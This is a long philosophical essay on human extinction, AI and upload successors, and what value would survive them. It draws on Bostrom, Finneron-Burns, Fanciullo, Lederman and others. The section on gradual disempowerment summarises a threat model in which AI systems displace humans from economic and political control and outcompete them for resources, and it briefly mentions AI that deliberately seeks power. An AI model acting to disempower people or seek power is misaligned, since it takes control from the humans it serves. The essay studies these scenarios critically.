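He did not predict that this would happen. Abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, if for example a mathematics module has to fit the language module it works with. And although he stipulated that the trading modules have no experiences, a real network of them might have some. The story is disturbing because no single step looks like a death. Each upload is only hiring help, and output rises throughout, so the economic statistics would show a boom.

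Bostrom gave his outsourcers no particular reason to make music, and in a second scenario he worried that even conscious workers might lose the chance to enjoy it. To give the culture-focused account a fair hearing, suppose the outsourcers make a lot of music. Some modules compose symphonies, others perform and review them, and a new style replaces the old one every few years. This is a reason to call the society cultured, but there is still nobody to hear the symphonies, however many the modules compose.

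### Unconscious heirs as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think people should try to prevent extinction, but propose creating artificial heirs in case that fails. They have in mind a slow disaster, such as irreversible climate change, that leaves time to prepare. Each heir would be a humanoid robot that studied a particular person and learned to reproduce that person's voice, tastes, knowledge and affections. The idea comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will replace her sick daughter if the girl dies. An algorithm would choose the traits that all the heirs had in common, which Lavazza and Vilaça expect to include rationality, an aversion to harming others and a tendency to appreciate everything that humans appreciate.

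They would like the heirs to be conscious, but doubt that anyone will know how to make them so. They regard sentient beings as the primary source of value, but argue that unconscious heirs would preserve part of that value. They think the heirs could behave morally, even accepting harm for another's sake, and that this would give the heirs a kind of value between final and merely instrumental. The heirs might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until beings like humans existed again.

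The possibility of restarting life is a good reason to build a machine that could do it, but it makes the heirs valuable only as a means to later conscious beings. A machine that could do the chemistry but contained no record of Mozart's music would serve that purpose just as well. The argument from moral behaviour is weaker, because nobody is better off when one unconscious robot makes a sacrifice for another. In the novel, Klara gives up part of what she needs to function for the sake of a human girl, who is conscious and could lose her life.

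Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, begins a reply to the proposal by making it more attractive. Many philosophers think that a person survives as long as a strong enough chain of memories, beliefs and desires links the earlier person to the later one. If a mental state counts as a belief or a memory because of what it does and not how it feels, an unconscious machine could continue the chain. The person would then outlive the human species as what philosophers call a *zombie*, a being that acts as if it were conscious but has no experiences. According to some theories of well-being, this could even be good for the person.

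Objective-list theories, the clearest example, hold that some things, such as knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, are good for people whether or not they bring pleasure. There is a strong case for them. Suppose a scientist dies happy, believing that her husband loved her and that her great discovery was sound, when he despised her and an assistant had faked the data. Most people would say that her life went less well than she thought, although she never felt the difference. Moore imagined a person who spends eternity enjoying beautiful scenery and admirable company that do not exist, and he was sure that this would be much worse than if they were real.

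A defender of the list can also point out that knowledge and friendship last through dreamless sleep. A sleeping doctor still knows anatomy, and friends remain friends while they sleep. If these goods can exist without experience for a night, it is fair to ask why they could not do so for centuries.

The doctor, however, will wake up and consciously use what she knows. Erler asks how many of us would want to live much longer if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, completely unaware of what we were doing, without ever waking up. We might acquire encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at writing, chess or the piano. We might even finish a novel that death would otherwise have interrupted, though neither we nor anyone else would ever consciously read it. He believes few people would want this.

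He is probably right, and the absence of readers matters to the result. A dying novelist might gladly accept a month of sleepwalking if it let her finish a book that her children would read. Without readers, she might still want it finished, as Sidgwick's artist would, but it is hard to see whom it would benefit. The test is better evidence about what is good *for* someone than about whether a finished novel is good even if it benefits nobody. To address that second question, Erler imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observers. He doubts that such a world has much value.

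An objective-list theorist can accept all this and still deny that pleasure is the only good. Knowledge and friendship may add a great deal to a conscious life and nothing to an unconscious one, just as the painting in the numerical example was worth far more with a viewer. This mixed position explains the case of the deceived scientist, which pure hedonism does not, as well as the case of the sleepwalker, which a pure list does not. A stricter theorist may insist that people reject the sleepwalker's years only because blacking out frightens them. But that theorist would find it hard to avoid concluding that a chess program with goals and a memory would have a better life each time it improved, which very few people believe.

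### What is left of music, humour, friendship and art

Unconscious machines could still compose, rehearse and perform music, producing the same sound waves with the same structure. Moore observed that someone might hear every note of Beethoven's Fifth and miss the relations between the notes that make up even its smallest beautiful parts. The machines, by contrast, could track all of those relations, perhaps better than any human critic, without hearing anything. The intricate pattern would remain and, for as long as the recordings lasted, somebody might one day hear it.

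Much less humour would remain. A joke is funny if it amuses someone, or at least if it would amuse someone who heard it. Old human jokes would still be funny in the second sense, because a person would laugh at them if one were there. But jokes that the machines invented for one another might not amuse any human who ever lived. An observer would then see one machine send a string of symbols and another respond with a burst of noise, and would have no good reason to call this a joke rather than, say, error-checking.

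Friendship would keep more of its outward form. Two machines could share what they know, defend each other and keep promises for centuries, which is more than some human friends do. But friends want each other to be happy, and neither machine could be happy or unhappy, so a betrayal would hurt nobody. Moore valued affection largely because it involves appreciating another person's mind, including what that person feels about beautiful things and other people. Machines without feelings would have nothing of this sort to appreciate in one another.

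The case for preservation is strongest for paintings and novels, because they are objects and can last. The old ones are also traces of people who had experiences. A late Rembrandt self-portrait records how one man saw his own ageing face, and it will still do so when nobody is left to look at it. Anyone who wants to honour the dead therefore has some reason to want the portrait to survive. This reason does not extend to new paintings by unconscious machines. Someone moved by the thought of art surviving in an empty gallery may be feeling loyalty to the people who made it.

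Culture-focused writers can say that music has value only if somebody enjoys it, so they need not defend symphonies that nobody hears. They would then agree with Moore's later view that nothing is good without experience, but could still be indifferent to whether the audience was human. However, a thriving machine culture would be no comfort to them unless at least some of the machines were conscious.

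### Whether machines could be an audience

Conversation with a machine is poor evidence of whether it is conscious, because developers train language models on enormous amounts of text written by conscious people. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss a test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner for signs of consciousness in how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation, leaving one's body and swapping bodies with someone. They think advanced language models could easily pass it unless developers restricted what the models learned. Even a machine that passed might be a zombie, with no conscious experience.

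Experts are unsure whether AI systems will be conscious. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by various dates. The median answers were 1% by 2024, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. Most AI researchers do not study consciousness, so these figures reflect expectations in the field more than research findings. In *Initial Results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities used competing theories of consciousness to weigh the evidence about particular systems. They concluded that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively, and was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler programs.

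In the emergency that Lavazza and Vilaça imagine, people could reasonably act despite this uncertainty. If humanity is going to die out anyway, heirs with a one-in-four chance of being conscious seem better than none, as long as their lives would be good if they were conscious. But the same odds are a poor reason for living people to let machines replace them. They would give up lives in which people certainly enjoy music and laugh at jokes, and there would be a three-in-four chance that nobody enjoyed anything afterwards.

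## Humans survive but lose reason, art or purpose

Most people who want to prevent human extinction want more than for human beings to go on existing. Finneron-Burns illustrates this with three scenarios in which *Homo sapiens* survives but loses reason, art or purpose. Anyone who finds one of these scenarios about as bad as extinction must care about more than the survival of the species.

### Three ways to survive badly

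Finneron-Burns describes a scenario, Last Man Standing, in which a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman. They can meet their physical needs and have children, but they can never rebuild the population. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare will prefer this to extinction as long as the survivors' lives are worth living, because those lives add to the total. Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would ask what the point was. Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if a small population survives in misery.

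This case is hard to interpret because it changes several things at once. The survivors are few and poor, and their line is about to end. To see whether numbers matter, suppose instead that five thousand people live comfortably on a chain of islands, and their descendants do so for a million years. They sing, quarrel, tell jokes and bury their dead. Hardly anyone would say that humanity was over. The couple's survival probably seems pointless because they are the last generation and nothing will come of it.

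In the Stupid Virus, a worldwide infection takes away people's ability to reason. The victims still belong to *Homo sapiens* but cannot use complex language, compose music or do science. In a slower version, people come to depend so heavily on technology that they lose their intelligence. Finneron-Burns thinks many would deny that humanity had survived, because the victims would not really differ from other animals. She adds that the people Parfit described, who care about the sciences, the arts and justice, should not prefer this future to extinction.

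She is right about physics and string quartets, but some other things that culture-focused writers want to keep might partly survive. Chimpanzees play and form lasting bonds without complex language, so the victims might still have friends and make their children laugh. The victims would also still be moral patients. Someone with advanced dementia has lost many of the same abilities, and hurting her matters just as much as hurting anyone else. If humanity has ended in this case, it is because of what people can no longer do together.

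The virus example is also weaker evidence about extinction than it seems. In the abstract of a paper, published by Queen's University, the philosopher Owen Clifton rejects the idea that extinction is bad because it would end rational activity. He adapts a familiar objection to utilitarianism, arguing that we have reason to make existing people rational but not to create new rational people. The virus is terrible for those who catch it, and a doctor who escaped infection would have every reason to cure them, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to create new people so that reasoning continues.

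In the Hell on Earth scenario, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a climate catastrophe or a totalitarian world government. Extinction would at least end the suffering. Humanity still seems to survive in this scenario, though Finneron-Burns suspects that most people would say it does not survive here either. If the government fell after a century and its victims' grandchildren lived well, it would be more natural to say that humanity had survived a terrible century than that it had gone extinct and come back, since the line of parents and children was never broken. The same reasoning applies to a virus that wears off after two generations.

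Finneron-Burns distinguishes the view that flourishing is part of what humanity is from the view that flourishing gives humanity its value. At most, the scenario supports the conclusion that if flourishing gives humanity its value, a wretched humanity still exists but there is little or no reason to prolong it.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, imagined a case, which Finneron-Burns recounts, in which human generations follow one another but each starts from scratch and never learns that there was an earlier one. Frick wrote that the species survives in this case but that much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Something would have to raise the children, but nobody need be stupid or wretched. Each generation could reason, fall in love and invent its own songs, and there might be about as many good lives as there would be for us. But nobody could inherit a song, and no generation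 would get far in physics because each would have to begin again with levers and falling stones. Writers who value culture would find some art in this case but no traditions. Anyone who wants a chain of generations, as Scheffler does, would find that nothing was passed from one generation to the next.

### A definition that includes human bodies

These cases lead Finneron-Burns to consider defining humanity by what humans can do and enjoy: their achievements in science and the arts, their ability to reason, and their flourishing, including their relationships. On that definition, however, humanity could continue after the last human dies, because uploaded minds or conscious AI might make discoveries and have emotions. She adds that they might live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and have more time for games. Toby Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about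 existential risk, where he writes that if people give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "humanity" in his sense should include them.

Finneron-Burns avoids this result because her definition also requires human bodies, so all three of her scenarios count as the end of humanity, as does replacement by machines. She recognises that she has to explain why bodies matter, since she has just argued that people mostly value the abilities. Drawing on the philosopher Bernard Williams, she answers that it can matter to us which species reasons and makes music because we feel kinship with our own kind, even though it makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos.

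Kinship is a good explanation of why people would grieve for humans in particular. But it does not support her claim that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction. Parents care more about their own children than about their neighbours', but they still think it much better for the neighbours' children to live.

Including flourishing in the definition of humanity also makes it hard to deny that humanity is worth preserving, but only because nothing counts as humanity unless it is going well. Someone who uses the word in the ordinary way can ask the more useful question of how strong the case for preserving the species would be if it had lost its happiness or its ability to reason.

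### Valuing humanity as one values great art

Frick wants to sustain humanity for its final value, not to maximise the number of happy lives. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports that Frick sees humanity as like wonders of nature, cultures and great works of art in this respect. Someone who appreciates the Sistine Chapel ceiling will want it to last without first estimating how much pleasure it will give future visitors.

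The comparison helps Frick with a puzzle he calls the Argument from Additional Lives. If extinction is bad only because it prevents happy lives, it should make no difference whether many trillions of people live all at once and then die out, or the same number live over a much longer period. Frick wants a reason to prolong humanity that is not also a reason to make it more numerous at any one time, so it matters to him that people can cherish a thing without wanting more instances of it.

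Finneron-Burns objects that Frick switches between humanity and humans. If he means that we can cherish humanity without wanting more humanities, this is true but does not help him, because there can only be one humanity. Even separate groups on different planets would belong to it. If he means that we can cherish humans without wanting more humans, then someone could respect the value of humans and still let them die out. Frick told her that he does not intend this conclusion.

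Finneron-Burns's objection exposes a loose step in Frick's argument, but Frick can repair it. A person can love an orchestra that has played for two hundred years and want it to hire a new cellist when the old one retires, without wanting it to double in size. That person values the orchestra, which needs new players to continue. Finneron-Burns's own comparison of humanity with a forest allows the same reply.

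The orchestra example also suggests a limit to Frick's view. If the players forgot how to play but still met every Thursday, people who loved the orchestra would have little reason to replace members who left. Since Frick values humanity for its capacities, he would have much less reason to want the virus's victims to have descendants, unless the descendants might regain them.

### Can humanity be worth more than the lives in it?

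Fanciullo argues against every view on which humanity's existence adds value beyond the welfare of the people in it. He first imagines a choice between people being born for ever, all with miserable lives, and humanity dying out around 2200 because nobody has any more children. He thinks we should clearly choose extinction, so any additional value humanity has cannot outweigh endless misery. He then asks how much it can outweigh.

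The difficulty appears in an example with 100 future lives, each worth either +1 or −1 to the person living it. Extinction counts as 0, and humanity's existence has an extra value of 10. The good lives then become bad, one at a time.

| Good lives | Bad lives | Total welfare | Welfare plus 10 | Compared with extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 10 | Better |
| 49 | 51 | −2 | 8 | Better |
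| 46 | 54 | −8 | 2 | Better |
| 45 | 55 | −10 | 0 | Equal |
| 44 | 56 | −12 | −2 | Worse |

Someone who counts only welfare prefers extinction as soon as the bad lives outnumber the good ones. With the extra value of 10, it is better for humanity to continue even if up to 54 of the 100 people have lives that are not worth living. With an extra value of 20, that limit rises to 59. Fanciullo sees no principled way to choose between such figures.

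One reply is that humanity has its extra value only if total welfare is not negative. This fits what Frick, Scheffler, and Kaczmarek and Beard write about wanting future people to live well. Fanciullo answers that the extra value then hardly matters, because it changes whether survival is better than extinction only when good and bad lives balance exactly. But the extra value can still affect how much extinction matters. If 51 good lives count as 1 each and 49 bad lives as −1 each, total welfare is 2, and an extra value of 10 raises total value to 12. That makes the loss from extinction six times as great, which matters when deciding how much to spend on preventing a pandemic.

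Under this condition, when the fiftieth good life turns bad, that person loses 2, but the value of the whole future falls by 12, from 10 to −2. It is hard to believe that one life becoming slightly worse could matter so much.

*Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) argues that many views with some kind of condition avoid the earlier objections entirely, although different versions have different drawbacks. Letting the extra value grow steadily, from zero at 50 good lives to 10 at 100, would remove the sudden drop. But the extra value would then always be a tenth of total welfare. For example, 60 good lives and 40 bad ones have a total welfare of 20, so the extra value would be 2. The extra value would therefore never change which of two human futures was better. It could matter only in a comparison with a future without humans, since 100 good human lives would be worth 110 and 100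 equally good artificial lives only 100.

A different reply is that some mixed futures are neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor exactly as good. Fanciullo explains this with Parfit's example of Einstein and Bach. Neither was the greater genius, but they were not exactly equal, because one more good paper would not have made Einstein the greater. The survival of humanity and the misery of its members may also be too different to compare that precisely. Fanciullo accepts that this reply is coherent. But if a future with 49 good lives out of 100 cannot be ranked against extinction, and a future with no good lives would be worse, then mixed futures must become worse than extinction at some point in between. He sees no principled way to locate that point either.

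Defenders can also accept that a boundary exists but nobody knows where it is. Fanciullo concedes that they could be right and doesn't claim to have shown that humanity has no additional value. People often weigh unlike things without a formula, so his complaint is less damaging than it looks. Nobody can say exactly how much pain would make an operation not worth having, but some operations clearly are worth having. Counting only welfare seems more precise partly because the numbers are given in the example. In practice, someone would still have to decide which lives are worth living and how much happiness makes up for another person's misery.

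It also has unwelcome results, such as favouring a future with 49 bad lives as long as there are 51 good ones. Clifton points out that a dystopia may contain more total happiness than a utopia. A million lives at +1 have a higher total than nine thousand lives at +100, but few people would think the first future more worth saving.

This leaves open what to think about the Stupid Virus. If its victims are content and welfare is just contentment, someone who cares only about welfare has no reason to regret the loss of language and music. To regret it for the victims' sake, that person must believe that reason and culture make life better even for people who don't miss them.

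### A world that no longer needs human work

The loss of reason would be a disaster that nobody wanted, but many people would welcome a future in which humans keep their minds and are safe and content while machines make the discoveries, run the institutions and produce the best art. In his August 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman described the fits of dread that this prospect gave him.

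Lederman grew up believing that one way for a life to go well was to make a discovery, and he feared that machines would leave people with nothing to discover. Only one expedition can be first to a place, and Robert Falcon Scott was devastated when he reached the South Pole in January 1912 and saw that Roald Amundsen had been there a month before him.

Mathematicians have had to think about this sooner than most people. The Fields medallist Akshay Venkatesh wrote in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025) that mechanical reasoning would change both what mathematics is and how people do it. AI now solves open problems, and *Math after AI* (2026) describes radically different responses. One critic, Weinreich, wants "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and university posts reserved for mathematicians who avoid AI.

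Lederman came to think that being first is not what matters. If aliens turned out to have discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we would not think his life had gone any worse, because he still relieved a great deal of suffering. That is convincing, but Fleming's patients needed him, whereas nobody would need a human to make such discoveries in the future that Lederman dreads.

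Lederman accepts that people would lose something real if they no longer had to work to meet each other's needs, since he thinks such work is good in itself. But he believes that a world without it could be much better than ours. Much of the work people do now is bad for them, and he thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of disease because it left nobody to rescue. People could play what the philosopher Bernard Suits called games, which are voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles, such as running a marathon. Chess has never been more popular, even though Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue more than twenty years ago. People could also try to understand what the machines had discovered, which Lederman thinks can be worthwhile even for someone who did not discover it first.

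In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom takes the idea further and suggests, as Lederman describes it, that loving parents might even give up raising their children. On this view, if a robot could teach a child better and would never lose its temper, a parent who insisted on doing the job would be selfish. Lederman is unsure. He thinks the value of helping one another with small things might outweigh our doing them worse than a robot would.

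Another, simpler objection is that some needs are for a particular person. A child who wakes from a nightmare usually wants her father, however skilled the robot is, and a widow wants her old friends at the funeral. A machine cannot meet these needs just by being better at comforting people. People would have to come to feel about machines as they now feel about their parents and friends.

Lederman compares what he would lose with the dialects of Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his parents-in-law live. The dialects have separate words for boiled and dried chestnuts, and every hundred yards of the path to one village's summer pasture has its own name. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places they pass. Even the old people do not want to go back fifty years, when they could not be sure of a meal. Lederman still thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the dialects. Today he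 feels part of a common human effort even when he cannot follow the details, but he fears that he would understand too little of the machines' work to feel part of it.

The comfortable future creates a problem for the culture-focused account. It is close to ideal by that account's standard, because it has better art than humans have ever made and billions of conscious people to enjoy it. Yet people who love the arts might be among the most upset by it, because they would want humans to write the great novels and symphonies. On the culture-focused account, it should not matter who writes them.

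### Prosperous people with little influence

Lederman's better future depends on machines continuing to look after people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that this would last. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they need people to function. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. Governments need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, firms and governments that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't, even if no machine tries to seize power. Governments that live on oil revenue already tend to be less answerable to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be too.

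Kulveit and colleagues think it would be hard to use one institution to correct another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have enough to live on but would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

In the worst version of this future, which Kulveit and colleagues call *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. That would be bad on all three accounts. Under *relative disempowerment*, people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this an enormous loss of human potential, even if the quality of life does not fall below today's, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. They compare the likely effect on human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America.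 Indigenous artists have modern tools and can reach wide audiences, and many produce remarkable work, but their cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

Critics have questioned how likely these scenarios are. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they still depend on AI being misaligned, and treats them as much less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

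Whether relative disempowerment would be bad in itself is a separate question from whether it is likely. If machines were certain to keep everyone healthy and rich forever, people would lose one of their main reasons for wanting power, which is to protect themselves against bad treatment. Kulveit and colleagues compare people who neither understand nor influence the economy to cattle on an industrial farm. But farmers also confine cattle and send them to slaughter, so it is hard to tell how much of our reaction is to the cattle's lack of control. A well-kept dog is a fairer comparison. Most of us would not want to live like even a very happy dog, partly because its owner makes nearly all the important decisions.

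People can control their own lives without having much influence over the rest of the world. A citizen of Iceland has almost no say in how the world economy develops, but she can still choose a career, help vote out a government and start a band. Humans with a tiny share of a vast machine economy might live much the same way if they kept their own towns and laws. The history of Indigenous peoples is a reason to doubt that they would keep them, since many lost their land and much of their self-government to more powerful newcomers.

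### What a good life already contains

Whether these futures are failures on the survival-focused account depends on what makes a life good. If contentment is enough, then contented victims of the virus have everything that matters, and so would humans whom machines kept as happy pets. Few people who want humanity to survive would accept that. If a good life also requires understanding, friendship, humour and some control over how one lives, both futures are serious failures even though people survive. But the survival-focused account then includes much of what a culture-focused writer wants, so supporters of the two accounts will usually prefer the same futures as long as only humans are involved.

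Survival-focused and culture-focused writers can still disagree about what has been lost. Suppose the people of a prosperous town slowly lose interest in music. They have close friends, tell jokes, play football and grow tomatoes, and none of them feels that anything is missing. On the survival-focused account, their lives may be as good as ever, because other pleasures have replaced music. A culture-focused writer will think something important has ended even if nobody is worse off.

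The disagreement is sharper when producing culture harms people. Suppose a city's rulers starve thousands of labourers to pay for the finest opera ever staged. On the survival-focused account, the opera matters only for what it adds to the lives of the people who perform or hear it. A culture-focused writer can condemn the rulers too, but has to accept that the opera makes up for some of the harm.

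Control over one's own life fits better in the survival-focused account. An orchestra may play just as well in a city where officials choose everyone's job and home, but the residents lack something that music cannot replace. In the comfortable future, people might still choose their own friends, games and studies, so they could have a good deal of control over their lives even though nobody needed their work. Whether those lives would be as good as ours depends partly on how much it matters to be useful. Lederman's parents raised him to think it matters a great deal, and he suspects that this explains much of his dread.

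## Conscious workers with no time for music, jokes or friends

In the second of his 2004 scenarios about competition, Bostrom described workers who are conscious, unlike the mindless outsourcers, but do nothing except work. Their jobs are dull and repetitive, and might improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They never joke, dance, play games, fall in love or raise children, because workers who did these things have lost out to workers who didn't. Lederman worried about the reverse, a future with plenty of play in which nobody needs people to work.

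Bostrom argued against the comforting belief that evolution will keep producing valuable things because it has already produced minds and music. He thought this record was weak evidence, because any beings able to reflect on it would look back on an unbroken run of successes, even if life nearly always died out before such beings evolved.

On his account, people enjoy music and jokes because such tastes were useful to our ancestors, and they may not be useful to whoever comes next. Human desires already don't maximize the number of descendants. A man who wanted as many as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. People can live this way partly because they reproduce slowly, so the economy has long grown faster than the population and left them with money for things like concerts. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and each copy would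 be ready to work. Their numbers might double every few days, until each worker earned barely enough to keep running and could not pay for its electricity if it spent its evenings playing music.

Competition has made life worse before. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over land. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though few people would have chosen it. He also describes a speculative future in which digital minds lose traits that no longer help them compete, much as whales lost their feet.

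But farmers and factory workers went on singing. Music has survived every earlier round of competition between human societies, which is some evidence that it hinders a society less, or helps it more, than it seems to. Bostrom could reply that those societies all relied on human brains and could not remove people's interest in music, whereas a company that ran uploads might be able to.

### Would the workers be happy?

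Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warned against guessing the workers' mood by imagining ourselves in their place. Their owners could adjust it with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery, and would choose the most productive mood. If that mood was joyful eagerness, the workers might live in something like paradise, with virtual mountain palaces to work in and no illness. If it was an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes, they might wish they had never been born. Human cheerfulness may have evolved partly to advertise good health and good standing, so it could disappear if it no longer impressed anyone.

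A future of miserable workers is bad on all three accounts, so a future of eager workers shows the differences between them more clearly. If welfare is just feeling good, a trillion happy uploaded accountants are an excellent outcome on the welfare-focused account. On the culture-focused account, nearly everything of value has been lost. On the survival-focused account, the accountants' feelings hardly matter if the uploads don't count as human and no other humans are left. If the uploads do count as human, they still lack most of what makes a human life good.

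Suppose someone offered you a pill that would make you love auditing so much that you never wanted to see your friends again. Most people would refuse it, even if they believed it would make them happier. They would refuse partly out of loyalty to their existing friends, which a newly copied upload would not have. But it seems they would also refuse because they think a life of auditing is a poor one, even for someone who enjoys every minute.

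### Whether showing off would keep play alive

Singing didn't obviously help anyone get food in the Stone Age either, so behaviour that looks useless can evidently be beneficial. One explanation is that it is a hard-to-fake signal of an individual's qualities. Only a fit peacock can sustain an enormous tail, and perhaps only a quick-witted person can keep a whole table laughing. If future minds also had to prove their qualities to one another, they might keep their jokes and songs.

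Bostrom doubted that the need for extravagant displays would preserve activities like music and jokes. Many displays in nature exist to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove what they can do. A bank deciding on a loan looks at the applicant's financial statements, not his Rolex, and an auditor might inspect an upload's mind directly. Finally, extravagant displays could survive without being worth anything, and Bostrom asked whether those of the future would be more like a nightingale's song or a toad's croak. In the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, for example, competing chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of property.

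His point about auditing is the most serious, because it applies to almost any display. But auditing takes little effort only when the auditor knows what to look for. An auditor could easily check how fast an upload does arithmetic, but would find it much harder to check whether the upload will have good ideas during a fifty-year partnership. To judge that, other uploads might still want to spend time with it.

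### Losing without shrinking

Bostrom distinguished two ways in which playful beings could lose to the workers. The workers might take over their resources until no playful beings were left, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Or the playful beings might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while their share of the population and of the world's wealth kept shrinking.

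A small difference in growth is enough to produce the second outcome. Suppose two populations start with 1,000 members each, and the playful one grows by 2% a year while the one that only works grows by 3%.

| Years | Playful population | Working population | Playful share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 100 | 7,200 | 19,200 | 27% |
| 200 | 52,000 | 369,000 | 12% |
| 300 | 380,000 | 7.1 million | 5% |
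| 500 | 20 million | 2.6 billion | 0.8% |

The ratio of the faster-growing population to the playful one rises by a factor of 1.03/1.02 each year, or just under 1%, and so by a factor of about 131 over 500 years. By then the playful population has never shrunk and is 20,000 times its original size, but fewer than one in a hundred members of this society ever tell a joke. If the same rates applied per day, as they might for uploads, this change would take less than a year and a half.

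Bostrom called this outcome a disaster too, because the workers would use up space, matter and sunlight that could have gone to something more meaningful. That assumes it matters how much of the universe goes to good lives. Someone who only wants music to continue could be satisfied with 20 million people who sing. The stronger reason to worry is that neither population could grow at these rates for ever. Once the territory ran out, the workers would own almost all of it, and the playful would have to rely on them to respect property rights. Bostrom questioned whether they would.

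### Where music, humour and friendship come from

Minds that did not evolve as we did may or may not have any use for music, jokes or friendship. That depends partly on what these things did for our ancestors. Researchers disagree about this even for music, which they have studied far more than friendship or jokes.

Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) argue in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding* that music helped people form and keep relationships in groups too large for the grooming that other primates rely on. A steady beat and repeated patterns let people predict what comes next, so they can sing and move together. Getting this right is rewarding, and they feel closer to one another long after the music stops. On this view, music may have begun as an invention and then changed human biology, as dairy farming did by favouring people who could digest milk.

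In the companion paper *Origins of music in credible signaling*, Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021) accept that people in experiments generally cooperate more after making music together. They argue that this effect doesn't show why music evolved, just as rain makes corn grow without falling for that purpose. If music made people generous, anyone who benefited from others' generosity without becoming generous themselves would have had an advantage. Music also seems an inefficient way to coordinate a group, since the cox of a rowing boat just shouts "row!". They propose that music evolved to give listeners information they could trust. A tightly coordinated war song would have shown rivals that the singers could act together, and a lullaby would have shown a baby that a parent was paying attention.

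The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks music is a by-product of language and other abilities, and called it "auditory cheesecake". Honing and Ploeger (2012) quote his claim that music could vanish and leave the rest of our way of life almost unchanged. Mehr and colleagues counter that music exists in all known kinds of society, that newborn babies respond to rhythm and melody, and that some people are tone-deaf because of a specific deficit. They admit that none of these facts is decisive alone. Harrison and Seale (2021), in *Against unitary theories of music evolution*, think both papers dismiss by-product explanations too quickly. Atzil and Abramson (2021), in *Musicality was not selected for*, go further, arguing that humans simply have good reason to learn music.

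The journal published 60 commentaries by 109 authors. In *Toward inclusive theories of the evolution of musicality*, Savage, Loui and colleagues reported that only three of them seemed convinced by the case against social bonding and that many saw bonding and signalling as complementary. Savage, Loui and colleagues were taking part in the debate they summarised, but they also raise a good objection to their rivals. If group singing exists to show how long the singers have practised together, it is odd that a steady beat makes it so easy for a stranger to join in.

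Each account leads to a different expectation about artificial minds.

| Account of music | When artificial minds would keep it | When they would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Social bonding | They are separate individuals who have to learn to trust one another | They are copies with the same aims, or can bind themselves to keep agreements |
| Credible signalling | They have rivals or dependants and cannot inspect one another's minds | Audits are cheap, or their interests already coincide |
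| By-product | They have the abilities it depends on, and it costs little | Someone redesigns those abilities to remove waste |
| Learned practice | They learn from a musical culture and have a reason to continue it | The reason to learn it disappears |

Most of these accounts imply that music would do badly in Bostrom's world, because he imagined identical copies, mind-scanning and ruthless redesign. But his point about mating matters less than he thought, because Mehr and colleagues find little evidence that music evolved to attract partners. People make music at every age, no part of musical ability first appears at puberty, and a large study of twins found no consistent link between musical ability and reproductive success.

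Laughter may have the same origin as music. Dunbar (2023) argues in *The origins and function of musical performance* that both, like feasting and storytelling, bring people together by releasing endorphins, the brain's own opiates. In *Inside Jokes* (2011), Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams instead explain amusement as the brain's reward for catching its own mistaken assumptions. Any mind that makes predictions will sometimes be wrong, so if they are right, an artificial mind would need something that serves the same purpose as humour, though it might correct its errors without finding them funny.

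In 1996, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides compared friendship to a problem in banking. People most need a loan when they are least likely to repay it, and a hunter with a broken leg most needs help when he has the least to offer in return. People therefore benefit from having friends who would find them hard to replace. Bostrom suggests that uploads could store backup copies in several places, and an upload that can restore itself from last night's backup needs such friends much less. It might still want company, if whoever designed it had left that desire in place.

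### What AI systems do now

Current AI systems write jokes, and researchers have left them alone to talk, although these systems did not evolve among rivals on the savanna and nobody has yet let them compete freely for resources. The results are easier to interpret if we separate writing a joke, judging that others will find it funny, and being amused. A colour-blind shop assistant can learn which ties customers buy with which shirts, and give excellent advice, without ever seeing the colours. A model could likewise write and judge jokes well without being amused by any of them.

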